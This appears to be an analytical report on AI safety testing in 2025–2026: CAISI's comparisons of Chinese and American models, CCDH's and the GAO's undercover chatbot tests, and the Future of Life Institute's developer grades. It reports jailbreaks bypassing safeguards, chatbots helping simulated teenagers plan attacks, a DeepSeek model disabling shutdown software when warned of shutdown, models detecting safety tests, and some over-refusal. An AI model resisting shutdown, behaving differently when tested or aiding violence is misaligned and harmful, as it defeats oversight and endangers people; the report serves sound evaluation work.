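On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI graded whether the models complied and how much detail they gave, but not whether they were right, so a confident wrong answer would count against a model as much as a correct one. This is a reasonable way to test safeguards, but it is a poor measure of how much the answers would help someone do harm.

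### What CAISI left unequal

In the GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI tested the American models through cloud services, with the developers' filters switched on. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding filters. The American scores therefore include the effect of filters, while the Chinese scores do not. CAISI discloses this difference and warns that testing the Chinese models through their developers' own services might give different results.

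The first report probably had the same problem. TechRepublic describes all the models as running locally, but GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed, so CAISI must have accessed them another way.

CAISI's comparison is fair for a company choosing between downloading GLM-5.2, which comes without a filter, and buying access to Claude, which includes one. It is a poor guide to whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully, and it doesn't describe what someone using DeepSeek's own app would experience.

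Country is also hard to separate from openness. Nearly all the American models in these reports are closed, and all the Chinese ones are open-weight. In the GLM-5.2 report, the American models CAISI lists for the safeguard tests are GPT-5.5 and three versions of Opus, all closed. The first report included gpt-oss, an American open-weight model. If TechRepublic's range of 5% to 12% includes it, gpt-oss resisted jailbreaks about as well as the closed American models, and openness can't account for DeepSeek's 94%. But Cisco's attack had succeeded against Meta's Llama, also American and open-weight, almost as often as against R1. The developer seems to matter more than the country, and a national average can hide that when each side has so few developers.

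CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models, because anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Open weights also let others add safeguards. Huawei and Zhejiang University built a version of R1 that, according to Huawei, blocks nearly all common threats.

### The argument over CAISI's motives

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the first report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The data cannot support the second claim, because CAISI had tested models from only one foreign developer, a Chinese company. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a favorable reaction to the report, which said CAISI had confirmed long-standing warnings about how easily attackers can subvert Chinese models.

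CAISI has an obvious interest in the results because its superiors want American AI to win, and they decided when the early R1 results would come out. Its safeguard tests are private, which stops developers from training on them but also stops outsiders from repeating them. Readers also can't always tell which models are being compared. In *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) pointed out that CAISI compared Kimi K3's score of 32.2% with an average of 76.2% for top American models that it didn't name.

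Some of CAISI's findings favor Chinese models, which suggests that it does not simply promote American products. In 2025 it reported that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also praised GLM-5.2's resistance to attack, with its usual caveats. CAISI said it chose the capability benchmarks for V4 before seeing the results, and it reproduced some of the Chinese developers' own scores to check that it was running their models properly.

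*美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), published in September by the Chinese business site Huxiu, is a translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, with a critical introduction by Huxiu's editors. The think tank wanted the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment covering jailbreaks and hijacking within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release. The editors replied that citing such "security threats" ultimately serves to lobby the US government to suppress China, and told readers not to take the report as objective fact. They were questioning the think tank's motives and were not responding to CAISI.

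American officials want to use the tests. The Just Security article proposes that test results should help decide which Chinese models the Commerce Department bars American firms from hosting. It also predicts that Beijing will dismiss any restrictions as "American protectionism", and argues that joint testing with allies would make them harder to dismiss that way.

Motive doesn't determine whether the numbers are right, though, and Chinese testers have also reported problems with Chinese models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, found that the rate of harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 rose by 200% (tripled) under attack, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Without the starting rate or the model's name, this finding can't confirm CAISI's figures.

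The two countries' testers also look for different things. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports CAICT's view that foreign tests emphasize malicious users and the risks of the most advanced AI, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with Chinese laws, policies and values. A Chinese developer could work hard on domestic tests and still do badly on CAISI's.

### The assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

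CAISI carried out its next assessment jointly with the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026. According to Just Security, UK AISI had published only on American systems until that year, so Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own UK AISI assessment.

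The two institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks on software or on a simulated company network. The institutes had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full capabilities, so the tests don't compare safeguards. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Weak safeguards matter more as Chinese models get better at hacking, because the attacks they attempt are more likely to succeed.

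In August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3's safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai's two-week delay evidently didn't produce safeguards that could withstand these techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the attacks, so its comparison deserves more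 caution than a neutral tester's.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited CAISI's finding in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees estimated that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing, which is trivial for a criminal group or a foreign government.

### Have Chinese safeguards improved?

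R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak in 2025, while GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests in 2026, even when CAISI picked the best of 30 jailbreaks. This difference is weak evidence of progress over the year because the two models come from different companies and CAISI had changed both the requests and the attacks.

For capability, CAISI has a way round this problem. It gives each model i an ability θ_i and each task j a difficulty δ_j, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

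1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − δ_j))).

CAISI can put models from different years on one scale by estimating all the models' abilities and all the tasks' difficulties together. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Teachers use the same method to compare pupils who sat different exams with some questions in common. CAISI could do the same for safeguards by measuring whether a model resists an attack instead of whether it solves a task, but it has published no such scale, so there is no trend line for safeguards.

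CAISI's tests of successive DeepSeek models show no steady improvement in security. R1-0528 was more secure than the original R1, but the later V3.1 was less secure than R1-0528. In July 2026, CAISI still rated DeepSeek V4 as probably easier to hijack than GLM-5.2, and FAR.AI's jailbreaks worked on V4-Pro almost every time.

The best evidence of improvement at DeepSeek comes from Fangcun AI, a Chinese group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. In October 2026, it ran 34 tests on a newer model, V4.1 Flash-1017. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the new model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. It still disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests when warned that shutdown was imminent, and in 2% when explicitly instructed to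 allow the shutdown. The tests mostly concern what an agent does on its own initiative, so they don't show whether V4.1 resists jailbreaks better than R1-0528 did.

Fangcun also noticed that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two of the models that CAISI compared with GLM-5.2. If newer models detect tests more often and behave better in them, scores could rise without the models becoming safer in ordinary use. American models detect tests too, so this effect doesn't clearly favor either country.

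On this evidence, Z.ai had by mid-2026 made a model that resisted well-known attacks much better than DeepSeek's 2025 models, but only when the attacker stated a malicious purpose. There is little sign that Chinese developers in general have improved. CAISI could check whether DeepSeek has improved fairly easily, because open-weight models remain available after their developers replace them. It could download R1-0528 again, run the 2026 attacks on it, and compare the results with those for DeepSeek's newest model.

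## Undercover tests of consumer chatbots by CCDH, CNN and the GAO

CAISI's findings are most useful to a company that wants to download a model or buy access to one, but most people use AI through a consumer app. Two groups published undercover tests of such apps in 2026, and both checked whether the apps would help a user plan an attack.

In March, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published *Killer Apps*, a report on its work with CNN that listed ten chatbots by name with their scores. The GAO, Congress's audit office, tested four chatbots in the spring and released its report in November. It called them Platforms A, B, C and D and didn't disclose which was which.

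### Two invented teenagers

For *Killer Apps*, the testers posed as two 13-year-old boys, Daniel in Virginia and Liam in Dublin. In November and December 2025, they tried 18 scenarios on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, and Character.AI and Replika, which offer chats with invented personalities. The scenarios covered school attacks, assassinations of politicians, and bombings of synagogues or political parties.

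Each conversation had four steps, according to a CNN article quoted in a discussion forum post (highplainsdem, 2026, *'Happy (and safe) shooting!' AI chatbots helped teen users plan violence*). The boy first asked questions that suggested a troubled state of mind, then asked about past acts of violence, then specific targets, and finally weapons. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, adds that the testers planted further clues, such as racist or antisemitic remarks and the vocabulary of incels, an online subculture hostile to women.

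Daniel and Liam's early questions gave the chatbot a reason to refuse the later ones, whereas a jailbreaker who escalates gradually starts with innocent questions to hide where the conversation is going. A chatbot that took the whole conversation into account should therefore have been more likely to refuse the last two questions than if they had been asked without the earlier ones.

The researchers counted an answer as assistance if it gave the boy something he could act on. Slides hosted by Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU online-safety platform, list what the chatbots supplied: places to buy weapons near a given location, advice on which weapons suit mass harm, and maps and layouts of schools and political offices. According to Voronoi, a data graphics site, the researchers sorted the answers into three groups. Claude assisted in 31% of its answers and refused in 68%, leaving about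 1% in the third group.

They judged separately whether an answer discouraged the boy from violence. Claude discouraged him in 76% of answers, more often than it refused, so some answers must have both discouraged the attack and helped with it.

The researchers analyzed 720 answers, or 72 per chatbot, with four for each scenario. CNN gives results for only the last two steps, so the testers probably ran every scenario twice. The published percentages are consistent with 72 answers per chatbot. For example, Claude's 68% is 49 answers, and its 76% is 55. At least five of Claude's answers therefore combined help with discouragement.

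### Which chatbots helped

The blog post *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes* reproduces CCDH's key findings, in which Perplexity and Meta AI rank last. Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks* adds the rate for ChatGPT. Each table entry that begins with "at most" follows from the figure beside it.

| Chatbot | Assisted | Refused |
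|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 0% |
| Meta AI | 97% | at most 3% |
| ChatGPT | 61% | at most 39% |
| Snapchat My AI | at most 46% | 54% |
| Claude | 31% | 68% |
| Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI, Replika | more than 50% each | less than 50% each |

Engadget reports that the ten chatbots assisted in about 75% of answers on average. Given the other five scores, the five in the bottom row must have averaged above 80%, which is worse than "more than 50%" suggests. ChatGPT therefore did better than most of the field, even though it assisted in more than half of its answers.

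Claude's lead was widest on discouragement, at 76% compared with an average of about 5% for the other nine chatbots. The average for all ten was 12%. ASIS International notes that Claude often included a crisis helpline when it refused.

Many of the other chatbots recognized warning signs. In several of CNN's tests, they expressed concern or referred the boy to mental health support, but a message or two later told him where to find a school or a politician's office. Their training had apparently taught them how to reply to a worrying message, but they didn't take that message into account when answering the next question.

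Character.AI also encouraged violence in seven cases, which no other chatbot did explicitly. In one, it told the user to "use a gun" on a health insurance company's chief executive. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, the user had not asked for a method. An attack success rate doesn't reflect this kind of failure, because proposing violence counts the same as looking up an address.

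### How firm is the ranking?

Gizmodo found the study limited in scope and statistical rigor, though still alarming. With 72 answers per chatbot, Wilson's method (also used for Cisco's test) puts Claude's true refusal rate between 57% and 78% and My AI's between 43% and 65%. CCDH says My AI typically refuses, but because its range extends below 50%, it could have refused most requests in this test by chance.

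Even these ranges are too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 72 answers were independent. Answers within a conversation affect one another, and two runs of one scenario probably resemble each other. In the worst case, all four answers in each scenario would agree, leaving each chatbot with only 18 independent results. Claude's range would then widen to between 45% and 85%.

The gap between Claude and Perplexity is far too big for any of this to matter, but the order of the apps in the middle is less certain. ChatGPT assisted at least 15 percentage points more often than My AI, but two equally safe apps would show a 15-point gap by chance about 6% of the time, even if all the answers were independent.

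Gizmodo calls Snapchat's My AI "just a ChatGPT wrapper", an app built around OpenAI's model, yet CCDH lists My AI among the two chatbots that typically refuse and ChatGPT among the eight that typically assist. If the gap is real, it probably comes from something Snapchat added or from a difference in model version. If it isn't, CCDH put nearly the same product in both of its main categories.

### Help that anyone could look up

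OpenAI called the study "flawed and misleading". The small sample gives this criticism some support, but a better argument is that much of the help was public information. Schools publish their addresses and often their campus maps. Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026) lists the addresses of politicians' offices among the help the chatbots gave, but politicians want voters to find those offices. Anyone could have found these addresses and maps in a minute with a search engine.

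A conventional search engine would presumably have scored close to 100% on the last two questions. Perplexity mainly searches the web and summarizes what it finds, so its 100% may mean little more than that it worked like a search engine.

The objection is weaker when a chatbot gives advice. A chatbot can copy a list of nearby gun shops from a map, but telling someone which weapon suits an attack takes judgment, and an inexperienced attacker may not know which web page to trust. The study counts both kinds of answer the same way. CCDH could have answered much of the criticism by publishing a separate rate for each.

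The objection also leaves out what the boy had already typed. A hardware shop does nothing wrong when it sells a kitchen knife, but most people would expect a shop assistant to refuse a customer who had just been talking about stabbing his classmates, even if the shop next door sells knives too. *Killer Apps* is best read as a test of whether chatbots act on warning signs, and a request for a harmless fact tests that as well as a request for a dangerous one.

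The study shows that eight of ten chatbots usually kept helping a boy who had given them good reason to stop. This is a narrower claim than its publicity made, and the study doesn't show how much closer that help would have brought him to an attack. Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, said that a user can move from a vague impulse to a detailed plan within minutes, and that the requests called for an "immediate and total refusal". The results support his call for refusal better than his claim about how quickly a user can reach a detailed plan.

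The objection that chatbots give out information available elsewhere weakens the discouragement scores least. A 13-year-old can find a map without a chatbot, but a reply that tries to talk him out of violence may help him even if he already has the map.

Claude's 68% refusal rate drew praise, but it doesn't show whether Claude over-refuses. Claude might also turn away a teenager who hunts with his father and wants advice on rifles, or one writing an essay on political assassinations. Testers could check by asking each chatbot the same last two questions after an innocent opening. A chatbot that recognizes warning signs would answer the hunter and refuse Daniel, while one that reacts only to the word "rifle" would refuse both.

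CCDH had already tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 with prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. It reported harmful content in 53% of GPT-5's answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4, according to Better Internet for Kids. CCDH campaigns against technology companies, so it is likely to choose scenarios that make them look bad. But it tested all ten companies' chatbots on the same scenarios, so that bias can't easily explain why Claude refused so much more often than Perplexity.

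### The GAO's covert tests

Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, asked the GAO to study malicious uses of AI. The GAO began work in December 2025 and ran its tests in spring 2026.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the agency chose two scenarios after talking to experts: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. The GAO used usage statistics to pick the four most popular platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and randomly assigned each a scenario and a letter. Platforms A and B got the bombing, and C and D got the grid attack. Investigators then prompted each platform until it had produced a plan.

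All four did so, each in less than 12 hours. Each platform's safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them each time with common techniques. The GAO then judged every plan viable.

| | *Killer Apps* | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Ten popular chatbots | The four most used |
| Tester's approach | Let violent intent show | Got round refusals with common techniques |
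| Tests per product | 18 scenarios, 72 answers | One scenario, once |
| What counted | Share of answers that helped | Whether a workable plan emerged |
| Names | Published with each score | Replaced by letters |

The GAO was stricter than CCDH about what counted as help. CCDH counted single answers, while GAO investigators checked whether a whole plan was workable. They did their own research and surveillance and, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), consulted the commander of a city fire department's bomb squad.

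The plans contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reported that investigators found misplaced roads in one case and an overlooked obstacle in another. The GAO had also agreed with its experts on which parts it could safely check, so "viable" is an informed judgment on a plan that nobody carried out. The safeguards still failed, since they are meant to stop bad plans as well as good ones, but the mistakes affect how much the plans would have helped.

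The GAO concedes in its web summary that the information "wasn't new", but says the danger was how quickly the platforms turned it into plans, within hours instead of weeks or months. This is a better argument than CCDH had available, because someone who can find every fact may still be unable to assemble them. The speed claim needs a comparison, ideally with investigators who had the same task and only a search engine, but the GAO's outline of its method doesn't include one.

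### Four plans from four platforms

The GAO's four successes in four attempts are decent evidence that a determined person could usually get past the safeguards these companies had in spring 2026. If investigators had only a 50% chance of getting a plan from a typical leading platform within 12 hours, they would succeed on all four about 6% of the time.

The GAO's tests are no evidence of which company had the best safeguards. The GAO tested each platform once, and a single run depends on luck and on which technique the investigator tries first. The scenarios also differed, so if Platform C had resisted, a reader couldn't have told whether C had better safeguards than A or whether plans to attack the grid are harder to obtain.

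Random assignment doesn't solve this. It stopped the GAO from choosing the scenario that would most embarrass a company, which is useful in a politically sensitive report, but it can even out differences between scenarios only over many runs. To rank four platforms, the GAO would have needed to test each one repeatedly with both scenarios.

The platforms did not differ in success, but they might have differed in the time they took. The GAO reported only that each took "less than 12 hours", so one platform could have produced its plan in 20 minutes and another in 11 hours. The GAO cautioned that the time depends on the topic and the user's experience, and with only one run per platform, exact times wouldn't have been reliable either.

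The letters hide which product wrote which plan, but they don't hide a ranking, because all four platforms had the same results on the questions about safeguards. Each gave usable information, resisted at some point, and gave way.

### What the four companies told the GAO

The GAO printed letters from all four developers. According to Mascaro, Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, and wrote that "we take the finding seriously". It also said it couldn't verify the findings. Google pointed out that the GAO had tested earlier models and said it was still improving them. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond, "as well as the work that remains". SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, said it "continues to work diligently" on safety with each release.

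According to ABC News, all four companies told the GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests. Google's point about older models is partly fair, because the GAO's tests were more than six months old when it released them, and the *Killer Apps* tests were at least two months old on publication. But a newer model isn't necessarily safer, and only repeating the same test could show that the weakness was gone. Companies could make Google's point about almost any published test, since developers replace their models faster than auditors publish.

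Anthropic's complaint is harder to assess. ABC News reports that the GAO shared its findings with companies that asked for them, but redacted specific results and model details from the report to prevent misuse. Knowing only that some version of its chatbot once failed doesn't help a developer much. Its engineers need the conversation itself to see which safeguard failed. If the GAO shared the conversations, the covert tests could lead to fixes that the public never hears about.

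The companies' tone had also changed. OpenAI had called CCDH's work "flawed and misleading", but it welcomed the GAO's. Perhaps it was only being polite to Congress's auditors. The GAO's report was also easier to welcome because it gave none of OpenAI's rivals a better score.

### Named and anonymous results

Publishing the chatbots' names brought Anthropic independent praise and Perplexity and Meta AI bad publicity. CCDH, a campaign group with no reason to flatter an AI company, said that only Claude reliably discouraged attackers, and news outlets repeated it. IBTimes UK singled out Perplexity and Meta AI in its headline, where parents who never opened the study could see the names.

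The press did not always blame chatbots in proportion to their scores. Harici put ChatGPT and DeepSeek in its headline and called them among the most willing to help, although its article gave ChatGPT's rate as 61%, well below the average for the ten. ChatGPT is the name readers know, and it was also in the news. AFP reported that the day before *Killer Apps* appeared, lawyers for the family of a girl injured in February's mass shooting in Canada had discussed their suit against OpenAI. Eight months before the attack, OpenAI had banned an account linked to the killer without telling the police. CCDH's summary of the study, which beSpacific's *Killer Apps* reproduces, mentions the case.

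DeepSeek became known for ending some advice on rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", which CNN, CCDH and Harici all quoted prominently. One strange reply out of 72 is weak evidence of how often a chatbot helps, but people remember it more easily than a percentage. In a test that names companies, one with a middling score can therefore look worse than one near the bottom if its chatbot gives the most quotable reply.

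The GAO's letters protected companies from that kind of comparison, but not from bad publicity. Mascaro named all four chatbots in her first sentence and said that all of them had created proposals for a terrorist attack. They included Claude, the best performer in March. The two results are compatible, because CCDH's testers let their intent show, while the GAO's investigators worked around the safeguards. A chatbot can be good at recognizing a troubled teenager and still help a patient adult with a cover story. Someone who read only the November news would not have learned that Claude had earlier outperformed other chatbots.

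If one of the four developers spent heavily on safeguards and its model resisted the GAO's next test, one result in the table would change from yes to no. Because the table identifies developers only by letter, the public couldn't tell which one had improved and could give each only a quarter of the credit, including the three that had done nothing. In a test like CCDH's, which names companies, the developer that improved would get all the credit. If companies are motivated by reputation, named results should push them to improve more than anonymous ones.

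Anonymous results put pressure on the whole industry. Hassan, who takes over the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027, said one of her first hearings would cover AI risks. At such a hearing, "all four failed" is a stronger message than a ranking because no company can claim to be the exception.

Companies whose chatbots aren't tested escape both kinds of pressure. CCDH did not test Grok, so the March ranking omits it. The GAO tested only the four most popular platforms, so Perplexity and Meta AI, the two that had done worst in *Killer Apps*, did not appear among the failures in November.

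The GAO had a legitimate reason for its secrecy. A parent can use CCDH's scores to choose an app for a teenager, but someone looking for help with an attack can use them to find the least safe app. The risk was small for *Killer Apps*, because much of the help was easy to find online. It would have been larger for the GAO, which had complete plans and had found ways past each platform's safeguards. The GAO could still have published how long each named platform resisted, or how many times each one refused, without describing the plans or how the investigators obtained them. But with only one run per platform, those numbers would have looked like a ranking and been unreliable.

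## The Future of Life Institute's grades for developers

The Future of Life Institute grades the companies that make chatbots, mostly on what they have published about their own safety work, whereas CCDH and the GAO judged the chatbots' answers. In the latest edition of the institute's AI Safety Index, from July 2026, no company scored higher than a C+.

### How the institute arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and uses evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. Researchers read system cards (the technical reports that developers publish with new models), company policies, research papers and news reports, looked up benchmark results, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral did not.

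The researchers sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover | Tests of model behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Whether the company and outsiders test its models for dangerous abilities | 0 |
| Current Harms | 9 | Benchmark scores, privacy, watermarks, incidents, military work | 4 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published rules for handling severe risks | 0 |
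| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for keeping control of very advanced AI | 0 |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers | 0 |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, positions on regulation | 0 |

Seven outside experts, most of them professors, then graded the companies. Not every expert graded every domain, and each decided how much weight an indicator deserved. The institute turned the letters into numbers on the US scale, where an A is 4, a B is 3, a C is 2, a D is 1 and an F is 0, and a plus or minus moves the grade by about 0.3. It averaged the experts' grades in each domain to get six domain scores, d₁ to d₆, and averaged those:

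overall score = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ + d₆) / 6.

The published results imply that the institute rounds down to a letter. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7, and OpenAI's 2.28 is a C because a C+ starts at 2.3. (The text of the institute's report calls 2.28 a C+ in one place, apparently by mistake.)

### How little depends on the models

Only four of the 37 indicators use tests of how models behave. They are HELM Safety, AIR-Bench (5,694 requests based on regulations and company policies), a trustworthiness benchmark called TrustLLM, and a set of six benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The indicator on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning records whether a company releases its models' weights and on what terms customers can retrain them, but does not test the models.

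The Risk Assessment domain covers whether a company looked for dangerous abilities in its models and let outsiders check, though its name also sounds as if it were about the models themselves. A company that tested thoroughly and found something alarming could therefore outscore one that had a harmless model but ran no tests.

The experts' weights are confidential. As a rough estimate, if the weights were equal, each benchmark would count for a ninth of a sixth of the overall score, or about 1.9%. A company that improved from an F to an A on all four would gain 4 × 4/54, or about 0.3 points, roughly the difference between a C and a C+.

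The HELM Safety averages, out of 1, show how far a model's results and its developer's grade can differ:

| Company | Model | HELM Safety | Current Harms grade | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3.6-max-preview | 0.98 | C- | D- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | B- | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | F | F |
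| Z.ai | GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | C- | D- |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | 0.80 | D- | F |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | 0.67 | F | F |
| Meta | Muse Spark | No result | D- | D+ |

Alibaba has the best average but a grade of D-. Gemini and Grok both average 0.87, but only if Gemini's zero on a test of social bias is left out. Including it lowers Gemini's average to 0.70, though the zero looks more like a technical failure than a sign that the model is always biased. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 has the highest score on AIR-Bench, which counts refusals, but by far the lowest on XSTest, so some of its caution is probably over-refusal.

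xAI's case is the most striking. Its HarmBench score rose from Grok 4's 0.40 in 2025 to 0.91 for Grok 4.3 in 2026, while its overall grade fell from a D to an F.

None of this makes the grades wrong, but headlines can misrepresent them. The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* used the December 2025 grades to name the most harmful AI, which the grades can't show. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) was more careful, telling business readers that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs. A buyer who relied on the grades could choose Google over xAI, although *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI broke both Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 for under $300 each.

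### Meta's D+, domain by domain

Meta finished fourth with a score of 1.32. There were no benchmark results for its main model, Muse Spark, so the score was based on the other evidence in the file.

Meta did best in Safety Frameworks, with a C-. In April 2026 it published a framework that rates models as moderate, high or critical risk for hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control. Experts liked its account of how a catastrophe might happen, but found that it disclosed no thresholds for chemical and biological risks. The framework also does not provide for an audit. On the institute's scale, a C means a basic framework that "lacks clear thresholds or governance detail", which fits Meta's.

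Meta got a D+ in three domains. In Risk Assessment, the experts noted that Meta had done more internal and external testing, but none for manipulation. In Governance, Meta had a reasonable written whistleblowing policy but lost credit for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticizing the company. In Information Sharing, it did not disclose its models' system prompts or a description of how the models are meant to behave.

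Meta got a D- in Current Harms. One expert called the company "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding. It got an F in Existential Safety because it had no published strategy, though the experts noted that it had started to engage with the subject.

Putting these letter grades into the formula gives (1.3 + 0.7 + 1.7 + 0 + 1.3 + 1.3) / 6, or 1.05. The remaining 0.27 must come from rounding, since the letters don't show how close each domain score was to the next grade up.

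### Comparing the editions

Seven experts graded six companies in the Future of Life Institute's first index, published in late 2024. The July edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025) covered seven companies. The institute added Alibaba that December and Mistral in 2026.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
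| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) |

Adding a company shouldn't change the other companies' grades, because the experts grade against fixed descriptions rather than on a curve. Changes to the indicators and the panel matter more. For 2026 the institute kept the 35 indicators from December and added two, on safety incidents and military work. Both additions probably lower more grades than they raise. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance program at Oxford, also joined the panel.

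On a panel this small, replacing one expert can noticeably change the scores. If all seven experts graded every domain and one was replaced by someone a full letter harsher, every company's score would fall by 0.14 points. In December, only 0.07 points separated xAI in fourth place from Meta in sixth. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C was a change of 0.03 points, which is too small to be meaningful.

The order of the top three is more reliable because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind finished in that order all three times, at least 0.2 points apart. Anthropic's score has barely moved in a year, so the Index didn't push it toward a B.

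DeepSeek's scores are a less convincing record of its conduct. It gained 0.65 points in five months and lost 0.55 in the next seven, and it still has no public safety framework. Z.ai's score rose and fell over the same periods. The experts may have changed how much credit they gave Chinese companies for following Chinese regulations. In 2026 the institute called this compliance the main reason for these companies' ratings.

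### Why Meta rose and xAI fell

Meta's score rose by 0.22 points from 1.10, and its rank rose from sixth to fourth. It would have ranked fourth even without the higher score, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below 1.10. Meta's new framework covered loss of control for the first time. It also promised a safety report with each major release and a published description of how Meta's models should behave. Meta also answered the institute's survey.

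New laws probably explain Meta's framework better than the Index does. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish one, and the institute itself links the recent updates to approaching deadlines in the US and Europe. Some of Meta's wording follows the statutes closely. For example, its promise to let employees report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" uses a phrase from California's law. The experts also noticed that Meta's attitude changed after a leadership reshuffle.

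xAI, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists under its new name, SpaceXAI, lost 0.52 points without weakening its framework, which dates from August 2025. Its grade went from a D to an F in Governance and from a C to a D in Information Sharing. It had answered the survey for every earlier edition but not this one. Sixteen of the 35 questions concern whistleblowing, which falls under Governance, and answering the survey is itself an indicator in Information Sharing. A good part of xAI's fall may therefore reflect an unanswered questionnaire.

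The experts also condemned the reported use of Grok to make sexual images of minors. But xAI already had an F in Current Harms in December, so the scandal could only slightly lower its score in that category.

No company appears to have publicly credited the Index with a change in policy. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions", but the article, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), names no company where this happened. He also said that more than half the companies now take part, after very little interest at first. Participation has grown since 2024 but not since December 2025. Five of eight companies had taken part by then, according to Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), and five of nine took part in 2026.

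### Weaker promises to pause

While the frameworks grew longer, the four highest-ranked companies weakened or dropped earlier promises to stop if their models became too dangerous:

| Company | Earlier promise | Promise in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fall behind | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
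| OpenAI | Release only models that pose medium risk or less after safeguards | Halt work on a critical-risk model until it has specified safeguards, but possibly relax its rules if a rival releases a risky model without them |
| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold | None |
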